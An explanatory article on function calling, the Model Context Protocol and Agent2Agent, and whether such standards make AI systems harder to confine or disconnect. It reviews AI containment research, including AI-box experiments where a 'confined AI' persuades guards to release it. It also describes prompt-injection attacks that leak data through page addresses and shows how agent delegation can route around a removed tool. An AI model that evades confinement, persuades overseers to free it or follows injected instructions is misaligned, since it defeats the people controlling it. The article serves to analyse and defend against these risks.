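# Tool-calling standards and agent protocols: do they make AI systems harder to disconnect?

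## What it means to confine or connect an AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot send an email or change a hotel booking. Tool-calling standards let it do so by writing a structured request, called a tool call, that other software carries out. Developers use a model provider's function-calling interface to describe their tools and receive the model's calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, lets AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence, find one another and hand over work. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes MCP as the most widely used agent protocol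 and puts the number of tools it supports above 170,000.

These standards give an AI system outside access, the ability to read from or act on systems beyond its own environment. Confinement means limiting that access. Computer scientists were studying confinement half a century before MCP, and much of what they found still applies.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) named the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it is given. Suppose a customer runs a tax program that somebody else wrote. The computer can already stop the program from opening the customer's other files, but the customer has to give it some private figures, and it might pass those to the program's owner. Such a leak usually leaves no trace, whereas a miscalculation at least leaves the customer with a wrong answer as evidence.

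Lampson listed ways the data could get out. The program could write it to a file that the owner collects later, send it in a message to another program, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that a second program could decode a message from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel because it wasn't designed to carry information. Some systems lock a file while a program has it open, so even a program that can only read files can signal by opening and closing one while the program's owner repeatedly checks whether it is locked.

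A confined program could not leak information in any of these ways if it made no calls on any other program. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed a more workable rule, transitivity, which lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or if the same confinement extends to it. The operating system would have to be trusted, and it would have to find and block every channel, perhaps by slowing the confined program down. Lampson warned that this could take a lot of resources and suggested a less demanding option, accepting a small leak and capping its rate.

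Two of Lampson's remarks matter for AI. First, confinement is a constraint that someone imposes when a program runs, not a property of the program, so a program that has run unconfined can be confined later. Second, Lampson does not guarantee that a program that works unconfined will still work once confined, so restricting it later may break it.

### Early proposals to keep an advanced AI in a closed environment

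Lampson worried about a dishonest owner collecting a customer's data. Later writers on advanced AI worried about the program itself, including what it might do as well as what it might reveal. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He compared it to being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over the years, you would surely find helpful advice to give them that also set you free. Vinge expected that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival. These were thought experiments about machines that did not exist,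 but the argument about competition does not depend on the machines being superhuman.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) applied Lampson's term to AI, formalizing an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposing a protocol for a more secure enclosure, hoping it might delay harm. *Thinking inside the box* examined a milder design, the Oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions, and concluded that even this design presents considerable challenges.

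Confinement is difficult partly because a perfectly sealed system is useless, since anyone who learns something from a system has received information from it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". The same paper reports a mathematical result by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, which shows that no program can always tell whether any other program would harm people. Such a checker would have to judge a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then does harm, but only if the calculation finishes. Its verdict would reveal whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine that in every case. The result rules out a perfect test for harm that works on every possible program, but unplugging a network cable doesn't require such a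 test.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, made cost the centre of the matter. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, and how to test one safely. They sorted containment measures by the burden on developers. A light measure costs about as much as adopting a software library, and an off-button within easy reach is one example. A medium measure brings noticeable losses in performance or ease of development. A heavy one severely hinders the system's usefulness, as when it may answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Earlier proposals were mostly heavy, and the three thought them too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. They also doubted that light measures would be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself. (*Containment*, *boxing* and *confinement*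 are interchangeable here; *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats them explicitly as one thing.)

Air-gapping a computer means physically separating it from outside networks. Developers may still create connections nobody intended to get around a technical problem, so the pressure to connect an isolated system can come from people who need to get their work done.

That pressure is now common. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents software for confining the code that AI agents run, calls network access "essential but dangerous" because an agent that writes software needs to fetch packages, consult documentation and call the language model, but the same network could carry stolen data to an attacker. Lampson raised the same objection to total isolation.

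### From producing text to taking action

If a customer asks a text-only model to cancel a hotel booking, the model can draft an email, and the customer reads it and decides whether to send it. A connected model instead writes a tool call, which the surrounding software passes to the hotel's system, and the system cancels the booking. The model produces text in both cases, but in the second a program acts on the text, possibly before any person has read it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between chatbots, which interact only with their users, and agents, which interact directly with the world, commonly by issuing commands to tools.

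A text-only system can still cause harm. Babcock and colleagues describe experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded people playing its guards to let it out, even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. However, a system that relies on persuasion needs a person to act for it, and that person can refuse.

An AI system can also be partly connected. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early model with live access to the web, could send queries to the Bing search engine and follow links, but could not fill in forms. *WebGPT* (2021) explains that a model rewarded for well-supported answers might otherwise edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source. The paper describes the risk from that model as very low, and adds that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with the model's capabilities.

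### Why withdraw access, and how much of it

The WebGPT paper's reasoning about whether to connect a model also applies after the connection exists, because the model may turn out to have a dangerous capability that nobody knew about when they gave it the tools. An attacker may also take over a tool, or plant instructions in a web page or file that the tool returns so that the model follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. A model may also misbehave with sound tools, for example by deleting records that nobody asked it to delete. A court or regulator may also order a company to cut a connection that works as intended.

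These situations call for different degrees of restriction: removing one tool, allowing only approved tools, allowing the system to read but not act, or cutting all outside access.

The natural response to a compromised tool is to remove it, which leaves everything else running. But as Lampson's transitivity rule implies, the agent may still be able to do the same thing through another tool. If a company removes an agent's email tool but leaves it a web browser with the user's webmail open, the agent can still send email.

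If an AI system is allowed only approved tools, it cannot use a new one until somebody adds it to the list. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes such a list for websites, including a ready-made set of domains from which programmers commonly download software components. *APPA* (2026), a paper on controlling how information flows through agents, warns that coarse lists make agents less useful, and that constant requests for human approval wear people out until they approve without much thought.

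A system can be allowed to read but not act, roughly as WebGPT was. The Codex settings let a user impose a version of this limit by allowing web requests that ask for information and blocking those that submit, change or delete it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, draws a related distinction between tools. A search tool that only reads may handle untrusted web pages, while a tool that sends email, updates a database or runs code may need the user's explicit approval.

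A system that is only allowed to read can still send information out, as was already true in 1973. To read a web page, an agent has to send out the page's address, and an attacker's instructions can make it put a password in that address. *APPA* warns more generally that prompt injection or faulty reasoning can turn routine read access into unauthorized disclosure. Read-only access prevents many kinds of damage, but it does not reliably keep information secret.

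The most complete form of confinement is to cut off all outside access, and some products start that way. When OpenAI's Codex runs on a programmer's own computer, its default mode keeps network access off until the user turns it on. The developer Simon Willison called it sensible that OpenAI also left internet access off by default in the online version, after describing an attack in which a planted script sends out a programmer's latest code.

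Withdrawing access from a product that people already use is different, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode shows. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the setting disables certain tools and limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists what users give up: live browsing, agent mode, deep research, image retrieval, file downloads and network access in the Canvas editor. These losses give a fair picture of what disconnection takes away, although users choose the setting and can reverse it. The setting does not make ChatGPT completely safe, because malicious instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect the model's answers, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*.

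### Changing protocols and cutting access

A protocol is a set of rules for how systems format and exchange data. In MCP, the client is the part of an AI application that sends requests, and the server is the program that offers tools. A calendar company might run a server through which any application with an MCP client could add appointments. The server becomes more worthwhile as more applications have clients, and adding a client becomes more worthwhile as more servers exist. This is a network effect, in which a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more others use it. The switching cost is the money, time and effort a user would need to move to a different standard or supplier.

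Switching protocols is different from disconnecting, and the two have different downsides. Bucknall and colleagues recount that on January 1, 1983, the operators of ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, permanently disabled its original protocol and left only TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic. ARPANET continued to operate as a network after the switch, whereas unplugging its machines would have disconnected them.

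A shop might have an AI assistant that issues refunds through an MCP server. If the shop moves to a rival protocol, it pays programmers to rebuild and test the link, and the assistant then issues refunds as before. If the shop disconnects the assistant, the programmers have little to do, but somebody else must issue the refunds, and customers wait if the shop has let go the staff who used to do it. The disconnection cost is what the shop loses when it removes the assistant's outside access without replacing it.

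A standard can be hard to replace even when the systems using it are easy to disconnect, and the reverse is also possible. According to Bucknall and colleagues, replacing TCP/IP had become effectively impossible by the 1990s, yet anyone could still take a single computer offline. The shop, by contrast, might replace MCP in an afternoon and still be unable to do without automatic refunds. Evidence that the industry cannot easily abandon MCP therefore doesn't by itself show that people can't restrict what an AI system reaches.

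Standardization could make AI systems harder to restrict later if a common format makes connections so easy to build that businesses build more of them and arrange more of their work around them. But businesses might have built the same connections without a standard, in which case the standard would have added little to the difficulty.

Another question is whether restriction points can be kept. These are places in the technical or commercial chain where someone can refuse, narrow or withdraw access, such as a registry, the catalogue in which clients look up tools, or a gateway, an intermediary that can log, limit or refuse the calls passing through it. Chan and colleagues argue that restricting what an agent can interact with also restricts the harm it can do. They add that layers which let a person intervene in an agent's actions are useful even when few organizations adopt them, whereas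 a protocol between agents is useful only if both sides have it. A common format may make restriction easier, because one gateway could then inspect calls to many different tools. But a gateway can refuse only the calls that pass through it, and only if whoever runs it is willing to refuse them.

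## How a model calls an outside tool

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find a free hour on Thursday afternoon and schedule a budget meeting then. Software has to search the calendar, report what is there and add the event. Whoever runs that software can refuse the request, so it matters which company's software handles each step.

### Function calling

A developer building the assistant on OpenAI's models first describes the tools. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, each description has a name, a note on when and how to use the tool, and an input schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and their types. Developers write the schema in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data. For the calendar, the developer might describe a `search_events` tool, which takes a start and an end time, and a `create_event` tool, which also takes a title.

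The application sends these descriptions to the model along with the user's request. OpenAI's service inserts them into the instructions the model reads, so the developer pays for them as text. A long list can also make the model less accurate. OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 tools available at the start of a turn. Its newer models can also search a larger collection of tools and load one when they need it.

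The work then goes back and forth between the model and the application:

1. The model writes a call to `search_events`, with noon and 6 p.m. on Thursday as the inputs.
2. The application runs the developer's code, which fetches the events from the calendar.
3. The application sends the result to the model, with an identifier that matches it to the call.
4. The model finds that 3 p.m. to 4 p.m. is free and writes a call to `create_event`.
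5. The application adds the event and sends back a confirmation, and the model tells the user that the meeting is in the calendar.

Without its identifier, the call in step 4 looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Budget review",
    "start": "2026-12-10T15:00",
    "end": "2026-12-10T16:00"
  }
}
```

Writing this does not change the calendar. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which documents the equivalent interface for Claude models. Claude receives only the description of the tool and any result that comes back, not the developer's code.

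The application can therefore check a call before running it. It might reject meetings outside working hours, ask the user to confirm the details, or refuse every call to `create_event`. OpenAI's *Functions* describes an interface for agents in which the application can mark a call as failed and return an error message instead of a result. The refusal takes effect regardless of what the model outputs next, although the model may still try another tool.

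The developer decides what the application checks. A user can approve or reject calls only if the developer has built a way to do so.

Anthropic, rather than the application, runs some tools, including web search and a tool that executes code. A single request can trigger several searches before the application receives an answer. The developer can leave web search off, but usually sees the individual searches only after they have happened. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use goes through tools that developers define and run.

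### From separate connectors to a shared protocol

OpenAI announced function calling in June 2023, in *Function calling and other API updates*. Earlier that year it had introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. Function calling let developers add a similar ability to their own products. From the start, the model returned a description of the function to call and the developer's code executed it, as Willison explained on the day of the announcement.

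Function calling gave developers a standard way to receive a model's request, but they still had to write the code behind each tool. A calendar company that wanted to work with ten assistants might need ten integrations. The model providers' formats also differed, and still do. OpenAI returns a call as a `function_call` item, while Anthropic returns it as a `tool_use` block.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 25, 2024) presented MCP as a solution to the need for a custom implementation for every new data source. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, drawing partly on the Language Server Protocol, which gives code editors a common way to support many programming languages.

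A shared protocol can save developers from building a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool. Ten applications and 200 tools, counting each outside service as one tool, would need up to 10 × 200 = 2,000 separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of 10 + 200 = 210 implementations. Adding an eleventh application would require up to 200 more connectors without the protocol, but only one more client with it.

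The figure of 2,000 is a ceiling, because few applications need every tool. If each of the ten applications used only 21 of the 200 tools, developers would need 210 separate connectors without the protocol, so by this count it would save nothing. The saving depends on many applications using the same tools. The count also treats every implementation as equal work and omits work still needed for each pairing, such as deciding whether to trust a server and arranging a login. It covers only the work of building connections, so it doesn't show how hard they would be to cut.

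MCP saved more work once Anthropic's competitors adopted it. OpenAI did so in March 2025, so a company that had written a server for Claude could offer the same server to users of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* reports that the company later added support for remote servers to its developer interface and joined MCP's steering committee. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body within the Linux Foundation.

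### The same request through MCP

With MCP, the assistant's developer no longer has to write the code that accesses the calendar. The calendar company, or anyone else, can write an MCP server that offers `search_events` and `create_event`, and the assistant connects to it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the AI application the host. The host creates a separate client for each server, so an assistant connected to a calendar and a file store has two clients. The host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only what it needs. The calendar server receives a meeting's title and time, but not the user's earlier questions about a medical appointment, unless the model puts them in a call. The host also controls which connections exist and enforces any consent rules.

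A server can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a program on the user's computer and exchanges messages with it directly. Willison's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) reports that the Claude desktop app ran its servers this way in MCP's first working version. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use.

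Whether a server is local or remote affects who can take a tool away. A user can delete a local server, while the operator of a remote one can change or withdraw it for every user at once. Unplugging the network cable would cut off a remote server, but a local one could keep editing files. Local servers can also use online services. The ready-made servers that Anthropic released at launch, when its app supported only local ones, included servers for Google Drive and Slack.

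Whichever kind of server the assistant uses, the client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, description and input schema, much as the developer supplied them in function calling. The host passes this list to the model, which writes its call as before. MCP therefore adds a standard connection between the application and the server without replacing function calling.

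The client then sends the server a `tools/call` request for `search_events`. The server looks up Thursday's events and returns them, and the host passes them to the model. A call to `create_event` works the same way. If the model has put the end of the meeting before the start, the server can return an error explaining the mistake. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends passing such errors to the model so it can correct the call and try again.

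Sometimes the server needs more information before it can act. If the user has a work calendar and a home calendar, the server can reply with a request to specify one. The client gets the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. A server can request confirmation the same way before it deletes something.

The list of tools limits what the assistant can do through that server. A calendar server that offers only `search_events` lets the assistant find a free hour but not book it. Similarly, OpenAI's older built-in connector for Google Calendar had tools for searching and reading events but none for adding them. OpenAI no longer supports its built-in connectors on models released after September 1, 2026, and directs developers to MCP servers instead.

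The developer can also let the model provider make the MCP calls. If a developer gives OpenAI's interface the address of a remote server, OpenAI's service fetches the tool list and sends the calls. By default, the service asks the developer's application for approval before it shares any data with the server, and each approval covers one call. The developer can restrict the model to named tools, or set the approval requirement to "never" so that calls go through without the application's approval.

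### A tool call in the 2026 format

On July 28, 2026, MCP's maintainers released a new version of the specification, named after the date. Under its rules, a call that adds the budget meeting through a remote server looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: calendar.example
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_event
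MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Budget review",
      "start": "2026-12-10T15:00",
      "end": "2026-12-10T16:00"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
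        "name": "ExampleAssistant",
        "version": "2.1"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the blank line are HTTP headers, and the lines below it are the message body. The body follows JSON-RPC, an older format for asking another program to run a named operation. Here the operation is `tools/call`, the tool is `create_event`, and the arguments are the ones the model wrote. The server will repeat the number 7 in its reply so that the client can match the reply to the request. A private calendar would normally also require a header proving that the user has granted access.

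Two of the headers repeat the operation and the tool's name, so a gateway can read them without opening the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server that processes the body to reject the request if the headers don't match the body. Otherwise a client could name a harmless tool in the header and call a different one in the body.

The `_meta` block holds information about the client. Every request must include the protocol version and any optional features the client supports, though this client supports none. The client's name is optional, and nobody verifies it. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against relying on it for security, so a calendar company that wants to block a particular assistant needs something harder to fake, such as a login credential it can revoke.

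In the previous version, from November 2025, the client had to send an `initialize` request before this call, stating its protocol version, features and name. The server replied with its own details and could issue a session ID, which the client had to attach to every later request. This exchange was called the handshake, and the server kept a record of it called the session.

Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that a lasting session made sense when one application talked to one program on the same computer. It suited large online services badly, because a busy service runs many copies of its server and uses a load balancer to spread requests among them. Either the load balancer had to keep sending each client to the copy that held its session, or all the copies had to share a store of sessions. McCaffrey (2026), one of the protocol's core maintainers, says in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise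 Infrastructure* that this made large deployments complex to build and run even when the tools had no information to keep between requests.

The 2026 version dropped both the handshake and the session. The protocol is now stateless, meaning each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer. A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's features in advance, but it doesn't have to. The change broke compatibility with the old message flow, although software can support both versions during the transition.

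Some tools still have to keep information between calls. For example, the calendar server might hold a slot while colleagues reply to an invitation. It can return an identifier for the hold, which the model includes in a later call to confirm or release the slot. MCP's maintainers argue in their post on the release candidate that this often works better than a session, because the model can see the identifier and use it with other tools. But the model can also pass the wrong identifier, and a server that doesn't check who is calling may let anyone who obtains the identifier use it. The specification therefore directs servers that require a login to check the caller's authorization every time.

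Each request stands alone, so a server can refuse the next one without first ending a session. Stopping work that has already begun is harder. When a client closes the reply to a remote call, the server must treat the call as cancelled, but the specification only recommends that it stop work as soon as practical. Tasks, an optional extension for long jobs, lets a server accept a job and return an identifier that the client can use to check progress later, even after losing its connection. Jaiswal's account of the release candidate describes cancelling a task as cooperative, meaning the server stops when it can. If an assistant has asked a server to send 500 invitations, disconnecting the assistant halfway through may not stop the rest from going out.

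### What MCP leaves to others

MCP standardizes how a client finds a server's tools, calls them and receives results or errors. It also has an authorization framework for remote servers, although clients and servers can agree on a different method. It doesn't determine whether a call is a good idea. If the model misinterprets which Thursday the user meant, it can write a valid call that schedules a meeting in the wrong week, and the server can't detect the mistake.

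The calendar service has its own permissions, which determine whether this user may add events to a shared team calendar, for example. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to control access, and it lets them show each caller only the tools that caller is permitted to use. But the permission a user grants can cover more than the available tools do. OpenAI's older Gmail connector lists tools that search and read email, but they require the `gmail.modify` permission, which also allows changes to the mailbox. Removing a tool from the list leaves such a permission in place until somebody revokes it.

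Each application decides whether to show a consent screen. The MCP specification uses a capitalized "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations. A person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, so an assistant that adds meetings without asking can still comply with MCP. An earlier version stated that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the lowercase "must" didn't make this a formal requirement under the specification's conventions. That version also stated that the protocol couldn't enforce its principles on consent and safety.

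MCP also doesn't guarantee that a tool does what its description claims. A server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes calendar events. The current specification requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but doesn't specify how a host decides which servers to trust. If a company wants its assistant to read calendars but not change them, giving it a read-only login is therefore safer than relying on the labels.

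## How agents find and delegate to other agents

MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A connects it to other agents that may have tools of their own. For example, an online shop's support agent can hand over a customer's entire dispute about a double charge to an outside company's billing agent, without knowing which tools the billing agent will use. The shop can then no longer tell what its support agent can do by looking at that agent's list of tools.

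### From agent card to result

The billing company first publishes an agent card, a JSON file that describes the agent, its skills, its address and the login it requires. Part of the card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Billing Agent",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://billing.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "securitySchemes": {
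    "partnerKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
    }
  },
  "skills": [{
    "id": "resolve-billing",
    "name": "Resolve billing problems",
    "description": "Investigates and settles disputed charges.",
    "tags": ["billing"]
  }]
}
```

Under the A2A specification, the double charge could then go through these steps:

1. The support agent's software fetches the card from a standard address on the billing company's website. It could also find the card in a registry, or the shop's developers could supply it in advance.
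2. The shop gets a key from the billing company. A2A leaves that exchange to the two companies, but the support agent must send the key with every request.
3. The support agent sends a message asking the billing agent to sort out the double payment for order 5530.
4. The billing agent opens a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "submitted" or "working". It could answer a simple question directly, without a task.
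5. The support agent follows the task by asking for its status from time to time, keeping a connection open for updates, or giving the billing agent a web address to send them to.
6. If the billing agent needs an invoice number, it pauses the task and asks for one. Work resumes when the support agent replies.
7. The billing agent marks the task as completed and returns the result, which A2A calls an artifact. Here it is a refund confirmation.

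A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected. The support agent can ask to cancel a running task, but the specification doesn't guarantee the cancellation will succeed. As with long MCP jobs, a shop that cuts the connection midway can't assume the work has stopped.

The two protocols often work together. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) expects an agent that receives a task to call MCP servers to do the work. The billing agent might look up the payment on one MCP server and issue the refund through another, and the shop would see neither server.

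### Signed cards and hidden tools

The support agent's software reads the card before having any reason to trust it. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for an agent-building framework, explains that anyone who can alter or replace a card can send the client's calls to a different machine or remove a login requirement. A2A therefore lets the publisher sign the card. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes, and signs those bytes with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the card.

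Signing a card is optional, and the specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. Ghumare points out in the guide's second part that a valid signature protects the card's integrity, but the client must still decide whether to delegate work to the organization that holds the key. This decision matters because a fraudster can sign a false card with their own key.

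A signature also doesn't show that the agent has the skills on its card. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined the A2A specification for security gaps and found no mechanism for verifying skills. An agent could advertise a false skill, collect confidential data from clients and return made-up results without breaking any rule in the specification.

Even an honest card lists an agent's skills rather than its tools. The example card offers to settle disputed charges, and a reader can only guess that this includes paying refunds. A2A's designers intended this and call the principle opaque execution, meaning that agents work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools. A company can offer an agent's services without revealing how the agent works, and can change the agent's tools without breaking its clients' software. The design also fits ordinary web security,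 in which a client sends requests to a service but can't directly access the systems behind it.

The drawback is that the client can't check what the other agent did. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, argue that opacity suits work between companies but makes it harder to find faults, verify results and assign liability. They expect businesses to need more detailed records than A2A guarantees. The billing company can still log and restrict its own agent's tool calls, but the shop has to rely on those controls because it doesn't run the agent.

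### How delegation gets around a removed tool

Suppose the billing agent can itself delegate to a payments agent:

| Agent | Its own tools | Can delegate to |
|---|---|---|
| Support | `read_orders`, `issue_refund` | Billing |
| Billing | `read_invoices`, `issue_refund` | Payments |
| Payments | `send_transfer` | None |

An agent's effective reach is the union of its own tools and those of every agent it can delegate to, directly or through others. If T stands for an agent's own tools and R for its effective reach, then

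R(Support) = T(Support) ∪ T(Billing) ∪ T(Payments)

= {`read_orders`, `read_invoices`, `issue_refund`, `send_transfer`}.

The shop now discovers that customers have been tricking the support agent into paying refunds they aren't owed, so it removes `issue_refund` from that agent. The support agent's own list shrinks from two tools to one, but its effective reach still contains the same four actions, because the billing agent also has `issue_refund`. The next time a customer demands a refund, the support agent can ask the billing agent to pay it. The model can do this without trying to evade the restriction, since passing a billing problem to a billing agent is a reasonable way to finish the job.

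If the shop also removes the tool from the billing agent, `send_transfer` can still put the same money in the customer's account. The shop could instead stop the support agent from delegating to the billing agent. The support agent could then use only `read_orders`, so it would lose the harmless invoice lookups too.

The union is the most that the support agent could bring about, assuming every agent does whatever another asks. In practice, the billing agent might refuse. A2A requires it to authenticate each request and check what the caller may do, so the billing company could block refund requests that arrive with the support agent's key. This is the least disruptive fix in the example because everything else keeps working, but it relies on the billing company knowing about the shop's restriction and enforcing it.

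The union is also hard for the shop to work out, because the cards don't list tools and the billing company can add a tool or delegate without telling anyone. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the shop would mostly have to rely on trust, since it can't extend its own confinement to an opaque agent in another company.

Developers could create the same problem by connecting the three agents with custom code, but A2A makes such connections easier to build, and each one is another possible way around the removal of a tool.

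### What would have to travel with the task

The billing agent can recognize the support agent's key, but if it passes the job on, the payments agent sees only the billing agent's key. The payments agent can't tell that the request originally came from an agent that isn't allowed to pay refunds. For the restriction to hold along the whole chain, agents have to pass on information about it with the task.

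AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) sets out what A2A specifies about permissions and what it leaves to others. AGNTCY is an open-source project that develops identity tools for agents, so it has an interest in the gap, but the specification supports its account. Applied to the refund, the position is as follows:

| What should travel | In the refund example | What A2A specifies |
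|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request began with the support agent | Each agent authenticates its direct caller, but A2A has no standard way to pass on the original caller's identity |
| Purpose | Investigate order 5530 without paying anything out | The message can explain this in ordinary text, but no standard field names the requested operation |
| Limits on further delegation | The billing agent may ask others for records but not for payments | Nothing |
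| Duration | The permission ends with the task, or earlier if the shop withdraws it | No rules on when a permission expires or how to revoke it |

The missing purpose field makes A2A requests harder to check automatically. An MCP request includes the tool's name, so a gateway can block calls to `issue_refund`. An agent using A2A might instead ask the billing agent to "make this right for the customer", which may or may not mean a refund. The billing agent's card can list the permissions that each skill requires, but the request doesn't specify which skill the caller wants.

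A2A lets agents involve a person. An agent that needs a login or an approval can pause its task with the status "authorization required". If its client is another agent, that agent can pause its own task too and pass the request on until it reaches someone who can decide. The payments agent could pause before sending money, and an employee at the shop could refuse. But an agent pauses only if it lacks a permission or its developer has told it to ask. The billing agent in the example already has permission to issue refunds, so it may never pause.

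A2A also doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, according to a draft addition to the specification that AGNTCY quotes. The agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an A2A extension has to define those details.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests one way to fill the gap. In its prototype, a made-up medical claim passes from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each request carries the immediate sender's signature and a separate record of what the patient's agent originally authorized. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering, including altered amounts and repeated requests.

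The one failure, the kind that matters most for delegation, came when the researchers added permission to approve reimbursements to what the patient's agent had given the hospital's agent. The software that checks the delegation path accepted the addition. It confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order, but didn't check that each one had received no more authority than the agent before it. The researchers were testing only this check. In a real request, an outsider would have needed the secret key protecting the record to make the change.

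A dishonest participant could also forge a valid record. In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent had the secret key because it needed the key to check the record. It created a new record that raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and passed the checks on the sender, the authorization and the path. Preventing this would require a record that every agent can check but only the original authorizer can create.

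The full set of checks took a median of about 5 milliseconds on one computer, not counting network time, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Getting every company in a chain to adopt the same checks is probably harder. The prototype avoided this problem by using four agents that knew the path in advance.

Ordinary credentials also make it hard for an agent to delegate only part of its authority. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for verifiable delegation across MCP and A2A, explains that nobody can change a JSON Web Token, a common type of signed credential, after the issuer signs it. Suppose the billing agent has a token for refunds of up to $100 and wants to give the payments agent permission for only $40. It can't narrow the token, and creating a new one would break the chain of signatures leading back to the issuer. It must either ask the issuer for a narrower token or pass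 on more authority than the job needs.

AGNTCY suggests an A2A extension in which the caller states the operation it wants, such as reading an invoice. The statement could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise an agent could gain a permission just by claiming it. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension. An agent that didn't support it would ignore the statement.

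### Support for A2A and evidence of use

Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025, with more than 50 partners, and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. In August 2025, IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A, which gave companies one less reason to delay choosing a standard. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026.

By April 2026 more than 150 organizations supported A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number at "over 100" technology companies. The figures are compatible, but neither announcement explains what counts as support. In August A2A moved within the Linux Foundation to the AAIF, which already hosted MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the AAIF had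 grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since its launch in December 2025. Membership is also a measure of institutional backing, and many of those members may have joined for other projects.

Named products are better evidence of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard connection between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside apps. Tencent is adding A2A to WeChat so that phone assistants can start messages and calls. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A support into their cloud platforms. This shows that large companies have put engineering work into A2A, though a cloud platform can support a protocol that few of its customers use.

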